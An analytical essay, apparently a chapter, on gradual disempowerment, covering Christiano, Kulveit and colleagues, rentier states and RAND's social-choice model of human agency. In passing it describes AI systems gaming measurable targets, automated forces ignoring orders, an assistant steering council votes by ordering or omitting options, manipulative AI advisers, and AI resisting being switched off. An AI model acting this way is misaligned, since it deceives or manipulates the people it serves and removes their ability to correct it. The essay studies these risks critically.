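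Governments could protect jobs by paying people to do what machines do better. That would preserve incomes, but it might give workers little sense of purpose, since they would know that nobody needed their work.

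## How people could lose influence without a revolt, 2019–2026

Some researchers think that people could lose their influence over companies, culture and governments without any machine rebelling, a process called gradual disempowerment. Only politicians who answer to the public have much reason to pay people for work that machines do better, and these researchers think that politicians could stop needing the public. Of the accounts researchers have given, this is the closest to the popular fear of the copilot becoming the pilot, because the AI systems in it mostly do what somebody asked them to do.

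### Getting what people can measure

An influential early account is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, began with the fact that machine learning improves by trial and error, and so does best at goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can test thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use trial and error to help him work out whether he should, because nobody can quickly measure whether Alice would help create the society he wants.

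Christiano expected this gap to widen until institutions pursued their scores at the expense of what the scores stood for. In a city with 1,000 burglaries a year, for example, residents might report 600. The police could cut reports to 400 by preventing a third of the burglaries, or by making the forms so tedious that a third of the victims who would have reported a burglary give up. Both methods lower the figure by the same amount, so rewarding an AI system for lower figures would not favor prevention.

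At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As institutions became more complex, Christiano argued, people would need AI for that job too, and would have to train it on yet another measure. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

This is the problem of Wiener's bottle factory on the scale of a whole society. However, people set bad targets long before AI, and they often fix them. For example, surveys that ask people whether they have been burgled catch many crimes that nobody reported. Christiano's argument therefore depends on AI exploiting measures faster than people, with AI's help, can improve them.

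In the essay's more violent second half, training produces systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. In one version, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Unlike the first half, this half requires AI systems with aims of their own.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this kind of worry into an argument about institutions. It has six steps:

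1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
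5. A loss of influence in one institution makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the most original part of the argument. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because someone pays the customer for their own work. None of these people has to care about the customer. If AI did the work, most people would no longer earn money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

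States depend on people in a similar way, because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order, as Soviet special forces did when the leaders of the 1991 coup wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. An automated army might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

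Culture depends on human audiences and believers. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose ground to rival groups, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology circulating with few human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in later training data, and a different company's model could adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. Still, Sydney spread mostly through people who found it interesting, and AI companies now usually train their products not to behave that way.

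Competition explains why people might allow this. Companies like Hammer Co. face it, and so do governments, since a country that keeps human commanders may fear a rival with faster AI commanders. Expectations about AI can also speed up the process. A student who thinks that AI will soon read X-rays won't spend years learning to do it, so hospitals later have fewer radiologists to hire and more reason to buy the AI.

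The argument probably overstates how much being needed protects people. Slave owners needed their slaves but gave them no say. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes although few employers need them. Laws, moral beliefs and organised pressure also matter, and they might survive even if people's labour is no longer needed, though nobody has yet seen a state that can do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on millions of workers, many of whom expect to retire one day.

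### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people control 90 of the 100 units an economy produces. AI raises output to 1,000 units, of which people control 150. They are two-thirds richer, but their share has fallen from 90% to 15%, and the other 85% goes to purposes most of them did not choose. If companies running AI then bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost three times as much, the 150 units buy only what 50 did, and people are poorer than when they started. Moravec described much the same bidding war.

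The paper compares relative disempowerment with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. The comparison is useful because it describes a loss that no measure of artistic output would reveal. But it leaves out conquest, and people who had never been conquered might find it easier to defend their position.

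Whether relative disempowerment is bad depends on what people want influence for. Someone who has a comfortable home and good medicine may not mind that most factories make parts for data centres. But they have little protection if those who control the other 85% later want the land under their home.

### States that live on oil

The best evidence for the political part of the argument comes from "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than taxes. A government that doesn't tax its citizens gives them less reason to demand a say, and it can use this income to keep powerful families and the army loyal. Profits from AI could have the same effects as oil revenue.

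Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Oil therefore seems most dangerous where institutions are already weak, and less so in established democracies.

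Norway's experience doesn't establish that a democracy could survive the larger change that advanced AI might bring. An oil state still needs people for most things, such as arresting protesters, running ministries and designing bridges, while advanced AI might do all of these.

### How one loss leads to another

People who lost influence as workers might hope to make up for it by voting. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since those with power in one institution can use it to gain power in another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence legislation and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have a similar interest in opposing some regulation.

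A remedy in one institution can also put more strain on another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would depend on the government for nearly all their money, and the government would get hardly any of its revenue from them. The paper calls this a shifted burden. Likewise, a government that controlled what AI could publish might protect people from manipulation, but it would gain much power over what citizens know about it.

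These examples show only that the losses could reinforce each other. Tobacco is a mixed example, because governments eventually restricted advertising and smoking fell steeply in many rich countries. The economic loss seems to matter more than the cultural one, because even if AI writes all the songs, companies will compete for people's attention as long as people have money to spend.

### Dependence that feeds itself

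*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same process as a threat to national security. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and later rejected any "handover" of society. In this account, AI first writes emails, then manages projects, and finally runs whole departments and supply chains. Each step makes business faster and more complicated, so managers need more AI to keep up. After a while nobody can switch it off, for the same reason that nobody can switch off the power grid, and armies can't give it up without becoming weaker than their rivals. The economy ends up running without people directing it.

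This explains how people can come to need something they once chose to use, but they may still control it. People have depended on power grids for about a century and still decide which power stations to build and what price to set for electricity. The comparison is more worrying if people also lose the skills to run the grid.

Researchers at MIT have modelled one way that could happen. People who learn things for themselves also add to shared knowledge. When AI gives them accurate advice about their own situation, they have less reason to learn, and shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. There is also a tipping point, because shared knowledge takes constant effort to maintain. The result assumes that people supply this knowledge, which is already less true in mathematics than it was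 in 2024.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave another reason why dependence might be permanent. He compared delegating work to AI with taking on 100 billion employees. People would have no alternative to this workforce, and it could stop them from dismissing it. He said that almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back, if AI systems count as "people". This claim assumes that AI systems would resist, so it is open to Pinker's objection that being clever is different from wanting something. Even without such resistance, the lack of an alternative would make a reversal very difficult.

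### Counting who can decide

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, but their paper doesn't define disempowerment formally. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment in military AI. RAND had published a candidate framework two months earlier, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). It uses social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

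Their model describes a decision by its decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle it. A minimal coalition is one that would no longer be decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed, or in other words which groups can settle a decision
- how many members a minimal coalition needs
- who belongs to the minimal coalitions, and in particular how many of them are human

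A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates the idea. Any three members can settle a vote, and there are 10 ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has 10 minimal coalitions. Now suppose that AI systems replace the members one at a time:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
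| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold 60% of the seats, but only 1 of the 10 possible three-member majorities is all human. People have lost less power than this suggests, because the three of them win every vote on which they agree, and the AI members can't pass anything without at least one of them. But if the two AI members always vote together, they win whenever the people split, whichever side they join. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the people would split three-quarters of the time. With a third AI member, the AI systems could settle any vote by themselves.

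Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Another route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee shrank from five people to three and then to one, the minimal coalition would shrink from three members to two and then to one. Every coalition would still be entirely human, so anyone who looked only at composition would miss the change.

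### Choosing the order of the votes

The remaining route is agenda control, which doesn't require an AI system to have a vote or a person to lose one. Three councillors have to decide whether an empty plot should become a park, a clinic or housing. They rank the options like this:

- Ana: park, clinic, housing
- Ben: clinic, housing, park
- Chloe: housing, park, clinic

Ana and Chloe prefer the park to the clinic. Ana and Ben prefer the clinic to housing. Ben and Chloe prefer housing to the park. So every option loses to another by two votes to one.

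An AI assistant schedules the votes, two options at a time, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option. The clinic beats housing, housing beats the park, and the park beats the clinic, so the option saved for last wins. If the clinic faces housing first, for example, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. The assistant can therefore pick the winner by setting the order, although people cast every vote and nobody breaks a rule. Councillors who foresaw this could vote tactically, which would change the winner, but the order would still determine the result.

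Such cycles may be uncommon. If three voters ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 1 case out of 18. The assistant could steer the result much more often by leaving an option out. Even if all three councillors liked the park best, it could get the clinic built by never mentioning the park, as long as at least two of them preferred the clinic to housing and nobody thought of the park unprompted.

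### An end state with or without AI

Moon and Boudreaux's model also has a formal end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". In that state, one group can decide every issue by itself, and no decision can be made without it.

This definition does not mention AI, so it also covers a human dictator, who is a coalition of one that can decide everything. Social choice theorists were studying decisive groups long before AI was a concern, and Kenneth Arrow used them in a famous 1951 theorem about dictators. Read literally, the definition even covers a committee of five people that acts only when all five agree. Its only minimal coalition is the whole committee, which can settle any question, yet its members are not powerless. To know whether humanity has lost control, one also has to know the coalition's size and members.

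The definition of the end state also doesn't make it permanent. If one coalition decides everything, including how to change the rules, nobody else can lawfully take power back. But people have often removed dictators unlawfully, and dictators die. An AI system might not die, and it might run the police. When Boudreaux explained in the June interview why control might be hard to recover, he relied on facts like these about skills, costs and the AI systems' own decisions, not on the mathematics.

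Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers test how AI changes who makes decisions, and that governments consider minimum numbers of human decision-makers in areas such as war and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations track their number of human decision-makers over time and check whether they could return decisions to humans. According to RAND, Moon and Boudreaux are developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model affects human decision-making.

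Checking whether an organisation could go back is probably the most valuable of these, because it tests effective control directly. Requiring a minimum number of people is easier to enforce but could achieve very little. If five committee members all do whatever the same chatbot recommends, the committee still has 10 minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. The imaginary loan officer who signs nearly everything would also count as a human decider, and experiments have found that people often accept an AI's wrong answers. Most real institutions lack a neat voting rule, so researchers would have to work out from what happens in practice who can settle a decision.

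### Owning AI or regulating it

One answer to the argument is to give everyone shares in AI companies, since owners don't need wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but doubt that it would preserve their influence. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example only partly supports their doubt, because the aristocrats mostly owned land. Someone with shares in every company would also own the new industries, as long as founders sold shares to the public and courts enforced the owners' rights.

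Share ownership protects people's incomes better than their influence, because owners may still have little control over what they own. Christiano imagined investors who try to use their profits to affect the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

Governments could instead regulate AI, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue or preventing AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, since the more valuable the forbidden use is, the more people will evade the rule. A country that acted alone might also fall behind its competitors. But rich countries have banned child labour for generations while some of their competitors used it, so a country can keep such a rule even when competition makes it expensive. Limits on AI might be more expensive, though, because a company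 might give up far more by forgoing AI than by forgoing child workers.

### Help from AI itself

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals could give them more effective control over events. He thinks refusing its help could be a grave mistake. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepts the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's related point that AI agents loyal to a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for them.

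AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible political system in which each citizen would have an AI trained on their needs and beliefs. Millions of these AIs would debate and vote on legislation in a huge assembly, consulting their owners on the issues that mattered most to them. People could get much more attention from lawmakers than they do now. But they could also end up approving decisions they don't understand, and whoever supplied the AIs could influence every vote.

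Loyal AI would help most with problems that come from ignorance and less with those that come from competition. Suppose the owner of Hammer Co. asks a perfectly honest and loyal AI whether to keep the workers. It replies that keeping them will bankrupt the company, and that every competitor's AI is giving the same advice. The owner now understands the problem but still has to dismiss the workers. Only a law or an agreement among the companies would change that. AI could help to negotiate and enforce one, so Davidson's point is a good reason for hope. But it depends on people asking for that kind of help while they can still insist on it.

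### Taking decisions back

Delegation disempowers people only if they can't undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, such as replacement systems and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Davidson similarly asks whether people could respond to problems as they emerge. People may notice a coup or an AI takeover too late to stop it, but a gradual process should give them more warning.

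The Dutch government used automated systems to check welfare benefits with little human involvement, and more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, according to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*. The scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. Voters, journalists and members of parliament could still hold ministers responsible despite the automation. But the correction came too late for many of the families, and it relied on the same human institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect will weaken.

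In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues more broadly that accounts of a gradual loss of influence include only feedback that makes things worse, and picture a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People protest, form movements and react badly to pressure. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

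Calls for a ban on superintelligence and the large majorities who want AI under human control support this criticism, but it is not entirely fair to Christiano. He expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. The more important question is therefore whether resistance would work. It could also make things worse, for instance if a frightened government used AI to suppress it.

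### The few people who control AI

Davidson guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in human hands or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of people gradually ceding control to advanced AI in a way that led to their extinction. These are personal judgements, and the wide difference between them suggests that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability.

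An interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes how power could become concentrated. Organisations with better AI could gain an advantage over others, and a few people at the top of each could replace employees with AI systems loyal only to them. Employees can leak, strike or refuse, so replacing them saves money and also removes a check on their bosses.

The danger that a small group will use AI to control everyone else has better historical support than rule by AI. Its precedents include the ruling families of oil states and the dictators who fit RAND's end state. Both dangers would develop in much the same way, with the powerful no longer needing everyone else and most people losing their influence. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* recommends asking why people who seize power succeed, rather than focusing on their greed, and treats their success as a result of how societies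 design their systems. On that view, measures that keep governments dependent on the public would help against both dangers. Loyal AI would help people keep control over machines, but it would also help a small group keep control over everyone else.

### What would count for or against the account

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because its early stages could look like success. Economic growth, low crime and satisfied citizens are compatible with relative disempowerment, so they aren't evidence against it. If every other outcome were treated as evidence for it, the theory would be useless for prediction. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

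Kulveit and colleagues would track, among other things, the share of the economy that goes to AI, the share of large companies' decisions that AI makes, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. The first two would show how much people use AI, but not whether people have lost influence. The third comes closer, but a decline could have causes other than AI. Other observations would test the argument more directly:

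- If competition drives the process, companies with many rivals should give up human oversight sooner than monopolies and public agencies with similar technology. If all of them give it up at the same rate, competition is not the main cause.
- If governments serve people because they need them, those that come to rely on taxes from AI companies should become less responsive to voters than similar governments that still tax wages. If they remain equally responsive for decades, the comparison with oil states fails.
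- If dependence is hard to reverse, organisations that try to work without AI should find it harder each year. If they can still do so after long use, or can rebuild the skills quickly, the claim of permanence is much weaker.

Organisations could start on the last of these now. A hospital or tax office could run one department without AI for a week each year, as a drill, and record what its staff could no longer do. It would also need to count how many good decisions they made, because a department that kept running but made far more mistakes would not really have recovered control.
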